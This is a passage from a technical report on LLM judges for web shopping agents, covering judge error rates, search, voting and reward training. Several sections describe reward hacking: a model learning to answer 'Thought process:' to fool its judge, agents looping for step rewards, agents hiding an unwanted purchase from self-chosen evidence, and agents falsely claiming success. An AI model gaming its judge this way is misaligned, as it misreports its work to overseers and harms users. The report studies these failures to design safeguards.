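| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 0.44 | 15% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's | 10% | 0.43 | 0–1% | 0.64–0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 0.33 | 0–1% | 0.64–0.68 |

The design improves kappa with every model, so the conclusion holds for overall agreement. The stronger model made WebVoyager's judge stricter, lowering its recall from 76% to 56%, and also lowered WebJudge's kappa.

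For false positives alone, the model matters at least as much as the judge's design. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10%, while the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o still passed 36% of failures. On the Browserbase runs, the upgraded older judges passed 26–28% of failures. A designer who copies the Universal Verifier but runs it on a cheaper model could lose most of the protection against wrong orders.

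Small differences between versions are also hard to interpret. When the team repeated tests with identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, mainly because the model wrote a different rubric each time.

### Why the results for WebVoyager's judge differ

A judge that agrees with people on 85.3% of runs can still have a fairly high false positive rate. In He and colleagues' study, the judge passed 58.3% of the 300 runs, and people passed 59.1% of the full set of 643. If people passed about the same share of the 300, the judge's errors were split almost evenly between false positives and false negatives. It would then have passed about 17% of the failed runs (its false positive rate) and about 87% of the successful ones (its recall).

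The lower success rate in the Browserbase set can't explain the rest. With a false positive rate of 17% and a recall of 87%, the judge would have agreed with people on about 84% of those runs. It agreed on 48%, so it must have become much worse at recognising failures. Several differences between the studies probably contributed:

- **Longer runs.** He and colleagues stopped their agent after 15 steps. Xue and colleagues found that agreement falls as runs get longer.
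- **False claims.** The judge reads the agent's final answer without the list of actions. Fara-7B often made things up, with about 0.8 such errors per run on WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 0.4 for an agent based on GPT-5.
- **A more lenient model.** On the same agent's runs, GPT-4V reported a success rate of 57.1% and GPT-4o reported 63.0%.
- **Stricter labels.** Rosset and colleagues fail a run for a single wrong fact. In one example, an agent read a research abstract correctly but reported an improvement of 6.2% instead of 2.8%. Labellers in 2024 may have missed or forgiven such errors.

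Nobody seems to have tested these separately. The first two have the best support, because Xue and colleagues saw both problems in other agents.

The tasks themselves aren't the main cause. When Fara-7B attempted WebVoyager's own tasks, the benchmark's judge passed 74.6% of its runs and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. Some of that gap, but probably not most of it, comes from the Universal Verifier rejecting real successes. Its recall is about 68%, so even if it had no false positives, the true success rate would be only about 56%.

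Researchers still use the older judge. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses it with GPT-4o to make its results comparable with earlier ones. The paper reports that repeated judgements varied very little, but this is not evidence that they were accurate.

### Who labelled the runs

The team that designed the Universal Verifier also built the benchmark that tests it, wrote the labelling guidelines and chose the agent. One author works at Browserbase, which supplied the outside annotators. This gives the verifier an advantage over judges designed around other definitions of success, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

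The labels behind the headline Browserbase results were not blind either. When the annotators first labelled each run, they could see the verifier's rubric but not its verdict. They then saw its verdict and reasoning and could change their labels. They changed 34 outcome labels, about 17% of the total, and 33 of those changes moved towards the verifier's verdict.

This made a large difference to some measures:

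| | Labels before seeing the verdict | Labels after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled as successes | 29 | 17 |
| Runs the verifier passed | 15 | 15 |
| Passes that were real successes | 11 | 11 |
| Recall | 38% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The counts are reconstructed from the published rates and differ slightly from the main results, which average three trials. The verdicts made the verifier look much better at recognising successes, because the annotators reclassified 12 runs as failures. They didn't make it look better at avoiding false positives, since precision is 11/15, or 73%, with either set of labels.

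Many of those changes were probably right. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. An agent might make the same sort of mistake with USB-C cables, and people can easily overlook it. But annotators who see a detailed argument for failure may also defer to it, and the study can't separate the two effects.

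The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other also depends on these labels. Before the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts, their kappa with each other was 0.57, while the verifier's kappa with their combined labels was 0.39. Raw agreement was about 79% in both cases, but the verifier marked most runs as failures, so more of its agreement could have come from chance. A fairer test would have a separate group check the disputed runs, with the arguments for both verdicts and no indication of which came from the verifier.

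No independent test of the Universal Verifier seems to have appeared by early October 2026. *VeriCUA* (2026) evaluates judges on human-labelled runs from an outside dataset, but it compares its own system with four others, none of which is the Universal Verifier. It also reports results separately for judges that can decline to decide. *AgentProofBench* (2026) could also be used for such a test. It links each wrongly accepted run to the condition it violated, so a designer could see whether a judge tends to miss wrong prices, products or addresses.

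## How judge errors mislead a search

The error rates in the previous section are for judges that score one finished run at a time. A tree search uses its judge to score many branches and follows those with the highest scores, so it tends to follow branches that the judge has overrated. Some of the judge's errors are random and change each time it scores the same page. Others are systematic, and the judge repeats them every time, such as overlooking the office address at the checkout.

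### Noise and selection

Suppose ten pages in the cable task all have a true progress score of 0.5, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1. The program follows the page with the highest score, which averages 0.65. The largest of three such errors averages 0.85σ, and the largest of ten averages 1.54σ.

If the pages are equally good, following the one with the luckiest score does no harm. But if one page is better and should score 0.6, the program picks it 63% of the time when there are two others and only 34% of the time when there are nine. So although a wider search is more likely to include the right page, a noisy judge makes the program less likely to pick that page when it is there.

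Scoring more pages also makes it more likely that one will pass a threshold by mistake. A page that deserves 0.5 has about a 16% chance of scoring above 0.6. With ten such pages, the chance that at least one does is 82%. A program that stops as soon as any page scores above a set threshold, as Koh and colleagues' search does, is therefore more likely to stop too early as its tree grows.

One remedy that takes little extra compute is to score the winning page again and use only the new score. If the noise is random, the new score is correct on average.

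### What more ratings can fix

The program can also rate every page several times and average the results. If each rating has variance σ² and the errors of any two ratings of the same page have correlation ρ, then the average of N ratings has this variance:

variance = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Five ratings remove 80% of the variance when ρ is 0, but only 32% when ρ is 0.6. At ρ = 0.6, no number of ratings can remove more than 40%. Dividing 1 by the expression in brackets gives the equivalent number of independent ratings, which is about 1.5 for five ratings at ρ = 0.6.

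Measured correlations can be even higher. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), models repeatedly decided which of two answers better followed an instruction. Errors in repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model correlated at 0.94–0.97, and those by the same MiniMax model at 0.66–0.71. By the formula, five votes would remove 2–4% of the variance for Qwen3 and 24–27% for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

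Averaging verdicts can still be worthwhile. Koh and colleagues' search did much better with 20 verdicts per page than with one, probably because a single verdict on their three-level scale couldn't distinguish most pages from one another.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the ratings share. If the judge overrates every page by 0.1, the ranking stays the same but every threshold becomes too easy to pass. If it overrates only the pages that look nearly finished, the program can choose the wrong page no matter how many ratings it collects.

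In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this on 50-city route-planning puzzles, for which they could compute the best route exactly. They had a small model, Ministral-3-14B, score the possible next cities, and looked at points where the right city wasn't the nearest one. When they averaged 16 ratings instead of using one, the gap between the top score and the right city's score fell from 20.5 points to 12.3, but the right city's average rank stayed at 5.11. A search that kept only the four highest-scored cities dropped the right one 57.5% of the time with one rating and 64.4% of the time with 16.

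### False positives across many branches

A false positive rate of 22%, like WebJudge's on Rosset and colleagues' internal runs, may sound tolerable for an agent that makes one attempt. But suppose a search produces ten failed branches and the judge's errors on them are independent. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.22)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

At a false positive rate of 2%, the chance is 18%.

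A judge's errors are rarely independent, because branches of the same task often share a flaw. Suppose the judge never passes a failed branch on half of all tasks but passes 44% of failed branches on the other half, perhaps because those tasks involve saved addresses. Its overall false-pass rate is still 22%. The chance of at least one false pass among ten failed branches drops from about 92% with independent errors to about 50%, but on the second half of tasks a false pass is nearly certain. A designer who knows which tasks those are can have the agent ask the user on all of them.

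Searching until something passes raises the number of answers but not their precision. Suppose each branch has a 30% chance of being right, and the judge passes 85% of right branches and 22% of wrong ones. The program submits the first branch that passes:

| Branches allowed | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 15% | 59% | 62% |
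| 3 | 49% | 30% | 21% | 62% |
| 10 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 62% |

Allowing ten branches clearly improves a price comparison, where a wrong answer does little more harm than no answer, but it more than doubles the number of wrong cable orders.

Precision stays constant in this example only because every task is equally hard. On a task that the agent can't solve, every branch the judge passes is wrong. Suppose the agent gets 60% of branches right on half of the tasks and none right on the other half, which still averages 30%. With one branch per task, precision is 62% as before. With ten branches, it falls to 44%, because the judge eventually passes a wrong branch on most of the impossible tasks and the search submits it.

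### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming tasks. They had models write up to 200 solutions per task, submitted the first that passed a basic set of tests, and used a larger set to identify wrong submissions. The share of wrong submissions rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and, on the remaining tasks, more of the solutions that passed were wrong.

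They also included a penalty for each wrong solution. When the penalty was four times the value of a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing power was free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. The cable example in this report has a ratio of five, so it is closer to these cases than to the usual benchmark, where wrong answers carry no penalty. But the evidence comes from code, and the share of wrong submissions rose much faster for some models than for others.

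Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends this work with a formula that also covers right answers that the judge rejects, tasks of different difficulty and correlated votes. For a single task, the formula multiplies precision by the chance that anything passes, which is the calculation behind the table above. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how the judge's errors combine with the model's ability to produce a right answer.

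Iyengar found that once one branch has passed, trying more branches can't improve the accuracy of a program that picks at random among the branches that pass. Iyengar also found, in a simulation based on programming tasks, that stopping at the first pass saved 5–25% of the budget and left the success rate about the same. The program could use the saved budget to check the branch that passed.

Iyengar also found that, on one set of programming tasks, the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because they measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that passed. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch. A designer who upgrades the agent's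 model should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates.

### Good branches that the search drops

A judge can also reject a good branch. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less of a problem, because the program can keep generating solutions until a correct one passes. That works for code, but an agent with few attempts has fewer alternatives when a good one is rejected. When Iyengar used a judge to filter software repairs and allowed only one attempt at each, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter helped only when the program could choose among several attempts.

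A wrong rejection at the checkout does fairly little harm, since the program can ask the user. It does more harm earlier in the search if the program drops the branch for good. Suppose that on the results page the judge scores the sponsored cable 0.80, a "best sellers" link 0.76 and sorting by price 0.70. A program that keeps the two highest-scoring options drops sorting by price, the only option that leads to the cheapest cable.

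PAC-CF, the method that Qian, Chen and colleagues propose, sets a limit on how far behind an option must be before the search may drop it. It derives the limit from past searches:

1. Run the ordinary search on a set of calibration tasks and record every option's score.
2. After each search ends, use a reliable check to find out which options led to a solution.
3. At each point where at least one option did, subtract the best score among those options from the highest score overall.
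4. Keep the largest of these gaps for each task.
5. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest. With *n* tasks and a target of 95%, the limit is the gap in position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up.

For a 95% target, the method needs at least 19 calibration tasks. With 99 tasks, the limit is the 95th smallest gap. During later searches, the program drops an option only if its score trails the leader's by more than the limit. If the limit is 0.15, sorting by price stays in the search because it is only 0.10 behind.

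"Irreversible" pruning in the paper's title means that the search won't explore a pruned branch again during that run unless the model proposes it again. The word doesn't refer to whether an action on the website can be undone. PAC-CF doesn't consider whether an action places an order, so an option that survives the pruning still needs the usual checks before the agent carries it out.

The method comes with a guarantee. On a new task, there is at least a 95% chance that the rule keeps a workable option at every point where the original search had one. This holds under several conditions:

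- The new task comes from the same mix of tasks as the calibration set.
- The search program and the judge haven't changed.
- The original search would find at least one workable option.
- The search follows its original path. Pruning can send it down a different path, and the guarantee doesn't cover the choices it meets there.

The rule may also keep a workable option and drop the best one. In the cable task, if the calibration counted any well-rated cable as a success, the rule might keep a route to a $7 cable and drop the route to the $6.49 one.

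Qian, Chen and colleagues tested PAC-CF on arithmetic puzzles, block-stacking puzzles and planning with software tools, using five search programs. On average, it cut model requests by 6–9% and tokens by 7–10%. Performance rose by 1.1 points with a budget of 100 requests per task, but by only 0.2 points with 500, which could be chance. One search program, ToolTree, accounted for much of the gain. Excluding ToolTree, performance at the largest budget fell by 0.9 points. On the arithmetic puzzles, PAC-CF kept a workable option throughout the original path in 94–100% of tasks, depending on the search program, which is close to the promised 95%.

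PAC-CF therefore saves a modest amount of computing power at about the same success rate. Nobody seems to have tested it on websites, where it would be hard to calibrate. Calibration requires finding out which branches could have succeeded, which takes a shop that can be reset, and a limit calibrated on a copy may not suit the live site.

### From precision to the decision to order

Under the commit rule described earlier, a right order scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 50, so the agent needs more than 83% confidence to prefer ordering to stopping. A designer might use the judge's precision as that confidence. In the previous section's example, where 30% of runs succeed, precision is 95% at a false positive rate of 2%, but at a rate of 22% it falls to 62%, which is below the threshold.

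| Confidence in the order | Value of ordering without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | −12.8 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 7.0 | 8.5 |

At 62% confidence, the agent shouldn't place the order by itself. At 95% it may, although asking the user is still better. These values assume the user catches every wrong order. At 95%, asking remains better than ordering outright as long as the user catches at least 40% of wrong orders. At 62%, the user has to catch about 73% for asking to be better than stopping.

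Precision over whole runs is only a proxy for confidence that a single order is correct. The published figures come from judges that could read the confirmation page, which doesn't exist until the order is placed. The figures also average over many kinds of task, not just purchases. Search can also lower precision. In the example with impossible tasks, precision fell from 62% to 44% when the agent tried ten branches instead of one.

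The designer can get a better estimate by running the search program itself on a copy of a shop, pausing each run just before the program would place an order, and having people label whether that order would be right. If 95 of 100 are right, the true share is probably between 89% and 98%, well above the 83% threshold for that shop and that kind of purchase.

### More votes and more judges

Extra votes raise precision only if they favour right answers more than wrong ones. Iyengar compared one vote with a majority of nine, drawing each vote at random from eight language-model judges. On difficult science questions, nine votes raised the share of tasks with a right final answer by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidate answers. On competition mathematics, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were each accepted by at least six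 of the eight judges, so a majority vote usually confirmed those mistakes.

Requiring a unanimous vote is stricter. If five votes were independent, a judge with a 22% false positive rate would pass only about 0.05% of failures, but also only 44% of successes. Correlated errors weaken both effects. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

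Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's majority was right on only 72.0% of all items. But the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Adding a different model as a second judge usually helps less than it would if the two judges' errors were independent. Suppose each judge passes 85% of right orders and 22% of wrong ones, and the program places an order only if both pass it. If 30% of the proposed orders are right and the judges' errors are independent, the second judge raises precision from 62% to 86%, which clears the 83% threshold. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel, precision rises only to 74%.

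Using another model is still better than using the same one twice. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors correlated at 0.24 on average between different models, and at 0.36–0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed. But even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a specialised scoring model, and the median of three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

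None of these studies used web agents. Two judges that read the same screenshots might share even more errors than two that read the same text, for example if the screenshots don't show the address.

### Fixed checks and a higher bar

The fixed rules suggested earlier for verifying a step can also guard the purchase. Before the program places the cable order, ordinary code can check that:

- the delivery address matches the user's saved home address
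- the cart contains one item
- the cable's rating is at least 4.0
- the total, including delivery, is no higher than any other total that the agent has found for a suitable cable

The code should read these details from the checkout and product pages, not from the agent's own summary.

If such checks catch four in five of the wrong orders that the judge passes, and never block a right one, the effective false positive rate falls from 22% to 4.4% and precision rises from 62% to 89%. This is a larger improvement than a second judge achieves in the example above, even with independent errors. The four-in-five figure is invented, so a designer would have to measure the real rate.

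*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends that a failed fixed check always override the judge's approval. The advice comes from several months of running programs that automatically rewrite prompts, mostly for legal review. The paper is one engineer's field report on small sets of cases, but the rule suits purchases well. For example, the program should not send a cable to the wrong address even if the judge approves the order.

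The program can also require a higher score for irreversible steps. For example, it might explore any page that scores at least 0.4 but consider an order only if it scores above 0.9. This works if high scores are more accurate, which isn't always true. In Iyengar's tests, choosing the candidate with the highest combined score from a set of judges and scoring models gave 86–93% accuracy on competition mathematics. On the science questions, the same method reached about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single vote by one judge.

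The threshold could also depend on how uncertain the judge is. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a judge check each step of a mathematical solution ten times, with a new explanation each time, and measured how much its verdicts varied. Between a right verdict and a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is too weak to authorise an order, but high uncertainty could be a useful reason to ask the user. It also can't detect a mistake that the judge confidently repeats in all ten checks.

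### Signs of trouble in the logs

To find out which errors are misleading a search, the program has to keep each rating as well as the average, along with the judge's full reply and the page it judged. It should also record the options it dropped and the order in which branches passed.

| Sign in the logs | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The winning page's score usually drops when the judge rates it again | Random noise | More ratings, and a new score for the winner |
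| Repeated ratings agree, but people or fixed checks disagree with them | Shared bias | Fixed checks, or a judge with different evidence |
| Branches that pass late in a search are wrong more often than early ones | False positives on hard tasks | A limit on the number of branches, then a question to the user |
| The search runs out of budget on easy tasks, and some of the dropped branches turn out to work | False negatives | A wider limit for dropping options |
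| One score appears far more often than the others | Unreadable replies that the program replaces with a default | Treat unreadable replies as missing |

The last problem is easy to overlook. In one of Wahi's systems, a program rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to people's. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with placeholder text, so the judge's replies contained no ratings. The software recorded a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating without warning. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program chose the broken instructions as the best version. In a search, a default of 0.5 for unreadable replies could rank a page with no valid score above one that the judge scored at 0.4.

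Yang and colleagues had a similar problem in an experiment where two judges debated. Their software recorded answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first reply, and it didn't save the original replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the large improvement came from the debate.

Wahi also recommends planting test cases that no honest agent can pass. On a copy of a shop, a designer could ask for a five-star USB-C cable under $1 when the shop doesn't stock one, and count only a completed purchase of such a cable as a success. Every pass the judge gives is then a false positive, so the designer can measure these errors without labelling any runs. These failures may be easier to spot than a wrong address, so a judge that passes none of them could still approve the order to the old office.

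## Training an agent on a judge's scores

If a judge doesn't check the office address during a search, the agent sends one user's cable to the wrong place. If developers train the agent on that judge's scores, it learns to skip the address check in every later task. A better judge at search time then has to catch a mistake that the agent makes by default.

### How a score changes the model

Several of the systems below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

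1. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state.
2. The judge gives each run a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that actions from runs with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from runs with a negative advantage become less likely.

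Suppose an agent attempts the cable task eight times. Seven runs get stuck in the search results and earn 0. The eighth orders the right cable but leaves the old office selected as the delivery address, and the judge passes it. That run gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven get −0.35. The version used in *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives every action in a run that run's advantage, so the update encourages leaving the address unchanged as strongly as ticking the rating filter.

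If the judge had passed six of the eight runs, each of those six would have had an advantage of only 0.54. So a false positive does the most damage on hard tasks, where the agent rarely completes the task.

A simpler method keeps only the successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. *WebGym* (2026) used this method to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's success on its test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. *Weblica* (2026) used a judge to filter a larger agent's runs and kept 51,700 for training. Its GPT-4o judge agreed with people on 88% of runs, but that rate doesn't show how many of the runs it passed had actually failed. If one in ten of the 51,700 had failed, the model would have imitated about 5,000 failed runs.

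### Training on copies

Yang and colleagues' agent makes 64 attempts at each task. On a live shopping site, one training task could produce 64 orders. *DynaWeb* (2026) cites cost, slowness and risk as reasons to avoid training on the live internet. Most developers instead use copies of websites that can be reset.

*WEBSERV* (2025) points out that agents training on a copied website can interfere with each other if they share one server, which can make training unstable. In the cable task, one agent might empty the cart that another has just filled, so the second would lose its reward. Giving each run a separate copy avoids this but takes more computing power. *DynaWeb* replaces the website with a world model. The agent practises on the pages the model predicts, and *DynaWeb* mixes in recorded expert runs to keep training stable.

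Training this way leaves out what happens after the run ends, such as a parcel arriving at the old office, a seller answering a message, or someone paying for return postage. The agent receives no larger penalty for placing an order than for scrolling. If it places a wrong order, notices the mistake, and places a correct one, it can still earn the full reward when the check covers only the latest order. A world model may even lose track of the first order, because it has no database to store it in.

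A designer can account for some of these consequences with the penalty for unrequested changes described earlier, which the program can calculate by comparing the copy's database before and after each run. For consequences outside the database, such as a seller acting on a message, the designer still has to choose the penalty by hand. Nobody seems to have measured how agents trained on copies treat irreversible actions on live sites, so this risk is plausible but not established. It is still a good reason to keep the order confirmation in the surrounding software, where training can't weaken it.

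### Pay for every step

Training on outcomes alone gives the agent little information. According to Hu and colleagues, a screen agent typically receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for everything else, over runs of 50 to 200 steps. A failed run doesn't show which step went wrong, so a designer may want to reward progress along the way.

Training an agent on a judge's scores can teach it to put off finishing the task. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for every step the judge rates "on track" and 1 for finishing. If it spends ten steps opening and closing the sort menu, and the judge rates each one "on track", it gets 5. Finishing adds only 1 and stops any further reward, so the agent gets more by repeating these steps until the step limit than by finishing early.

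Making later rewards worth less doesn't fix this. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, idling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.95. Finishing immediately is worth more only if γ is below 0.5. A reward ten steps away would then lose more than 99.9% of its value, so the agent would have almost no reason to work towards an order.

Agents tend to repeat themselves even when they aren't rewarded for it. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to imitate human demonstrations often got stuck scrolling down. *WebGym* adds a penalty for repeated actions, which would probably apply to endless scrolling. An agent that sorts by price, then by rating, then by price again might avoid the penalty, because the page changes each time.

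### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a way to pay for progress without paying for loops. It starts from a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, such as the judge's progress score. For a step from state s to state s′, the program adds this to the ordinary reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a better state and loses about as much when it moves back. Here is a run with γ = 1 in which the agent wastes two steps on the rating filter:

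| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the rating filter | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Untick it | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tick it again | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Continue to the checkout | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Place the order, which ends the run | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The shaping rewards add up to −0.2, and they would add up to the same number without the detour. Over a run of T steps, each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

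total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the program sets Φ to 0 when a run ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which behaviour is best. They only give the agent earlier feedback on which steps are helping.

The final Φ must be set to 0, even when the agent runs out of steps. Otherwise, an agent that stops at the checkout keeps a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for an order it never placed.

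### When the potential is a noisy judge

The guarantee holds even if Φ is inaccurate. If the judge overrates the shop's guide to cable types, the agent gains too much reward when it opens the guide and loses the excess when it leaves. The error may slow learning, but it doesn't make opening the guide worth more over the whole run.

This works only if the same score appears in both places. A program that has the judge rate a page on arrival and again on departure will get two different numbers. If the errors are random, loops still add no reward on average, though the rewards become noisier. If the errors follow a pattern, the agent can exploit them by looping. For example, a judge that reads the agent's notes might give a page 0.6 on arrival, when the notes sound confident, and 0.4 on departure. Each loop would then add 0.2 to the agent's total reward. The program should score each state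 once, store the number and use it for both steps.

Shaping has no effect in a version of GRPO that compares runs by their total reward, because the shaping rewards add up to the same amount for every run from the same scored start. It helps only when the program credits each step separately. Shaping also doesn't change the final verdict, so if the judge approves orders sent to the old office, sending them there still earns the highest reward.

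### A reward model trained on the agent's own runs

Qi and colleagues' system, WebRL, was an early success in training web agents with a learned judge. They had agents attempt variations of existing WebArena tasks, labeled the runs with programmed checks, and trained a language model to predict the labels. This judge is given the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, and the reward is 1 if it assigns "YES" a higher probability than "NO". Many of the runs came from WebRL itself, so the judge was trained on examples of the mistakes that WebRL's agent makes.

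Training proceeds in phases, and each phase builds new tasks from the ones the agent failed in the phase before. A second model, the critic, estimates the chance of success from each page, written V(s). Qi and colleagues use it to give each step its own advantage:

advantage = ½ [r + V(s′) − V(s)] + ½ [R − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step, which is 0 until the end of the run, and R is the final verdict. The first bracket has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. Suppose a step raises V from 0.4 to 0.6. If the run succeeds, the step's advantage is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the run fails, it is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, so a helpful step gets only a small penalty for a later mistake.

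On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B completed 4.8% before training, 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations and 42.4% after WebRL. Its success on the shopping tasks rose from 11.1% to 31.1%. These 2024 results come from old models, but a gain this large is very unlikely to be luck.

WebRL stores successful runs and reuses some of them in later phases, so the agent may learn several times from an order that the judge wrongly passed. WebRL also creates new tasks from failures, so it won't create extra practice on a task the judge wrongly passed.

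### Unanimous votes

Yang and colleagues' ZeroGUI trains agents for desktop and phone software without human labels. GPT-4o generates the tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B judges each attempt four times. The agent earns the reward only if all four verdicts are "success". The judge receives every screenshot but none of the agent's messages, because the agent may claim success when it has failed.

The team tested these choices by labelling a sample of runs by hand, measuring several versions of the judge, and training a separate agent with each version. The last column gives the agents' success on browser, email and video-player tasks. The number of false positives is calculated from precision and recall.

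| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positives per 100 real successes | Trained agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| The same plus the agent's messages | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

Training on scores from the judge with the highest recall produced the worst agent, and training on scores from the judge with the fewest false positives produced the best. The differences in success are small and each setting has only one figure, so this is only moderate evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives. But it supports leaving the agent's own account of what it did out of the judge's input.

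The four votes were far from independent. If they had been, a judge with 61.7% recall would have passed only about 14% of real successes on all four votes, instead of 51.1%. Most of the remaining false positives are probably mistakes the judge repeats on every vote.

Overall gains were modest. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the stronger of two agents improved from 17.7% to 18.2% after the first stage of training. It reached 20.2% after a second stage, in which it practised on the test tasks themselves and the judge supplied the rewards.

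An agent also has to learn when to give up. Yang and colleagues included impossible tasks in the training set, where the right response was to report failure. Agents trained on these tasks handled 41.3% of impossible test tasks correctly, compared with 22.1% for agents trained without them. A shopping agent needs the same training, or it may buy a 3.9-star cable when the shop has nothing better.

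### Agents that collect their own evidence

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose the evidence. When the agent finishes, it selects a few of its actions and the pages that followed them. If none of these prove that the task is done, it can take extra steps to find proof. For instance, after placing the cable order, it could open the order details and submit the page with the delivery address as evidence.

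The judge, DeepSeek-R1, receives only this selection and evaluates it three times. The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the judge finds the task complete in at least two of the three evaluations. It loses 1 for a badly formatted answer. The 0.2 rewards partial progress, but the agent can earn it only once, so it gains nothing by repeating the same steps.

Cai and colleagues tested this on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 10.1% of them at first, 26.8% after imitating runs by larger models, and 36.2% after training on the judge's rewards. The last increase is about 13 tasks. Training on the judge's rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B only from 30.2% to 30.4%. A different language-model judge produced the final scores, so some of the improvement could come from runs that only look better to judges.

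The judge can miss unwanted purchases, because the agent chooses the evidence and the judge is instructed to assume that anything missing from it didn't happen. This rule works when the agent has to prove that it did something, such as changing the address, because it gets no credit without proof. But an agent that accepted an unwanted warranty can leave that page out, and the judge will assume there was no warranty. A designer could avoid this by having the program add certain pages to every submission, including the cart and the order details.

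### A judge that passed empty answers

A trained agent can also learn behaviour that any person would recognise as failure. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which they trained a model on reasoning questions, not web tasks. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer. During training, the answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

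The team then gave ten empty answers of this sort to many judges. On one set of questions from several subjects, "Thought process:" alone produced these false positive rates:

| Judge | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist such answers | 0.0% |

All of these judges were given the correct answer. Asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably.

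As a fix, the team trained the last judge in the table on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled as wrong. It almost never passed an empty answer, and its agreement with people remained very high (kappa 0.90). A larger version still passed a lone comma 5.1% of the time on another benchmark.

For a web agent, the closest equivalent is a message that says "I've ordered the cable" when the agent hasn't opened a product page. A developer could make training examples for this too by cutting off successful runs before the purchase and attaching the original final message.

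### Predicting which loophole the agent will find

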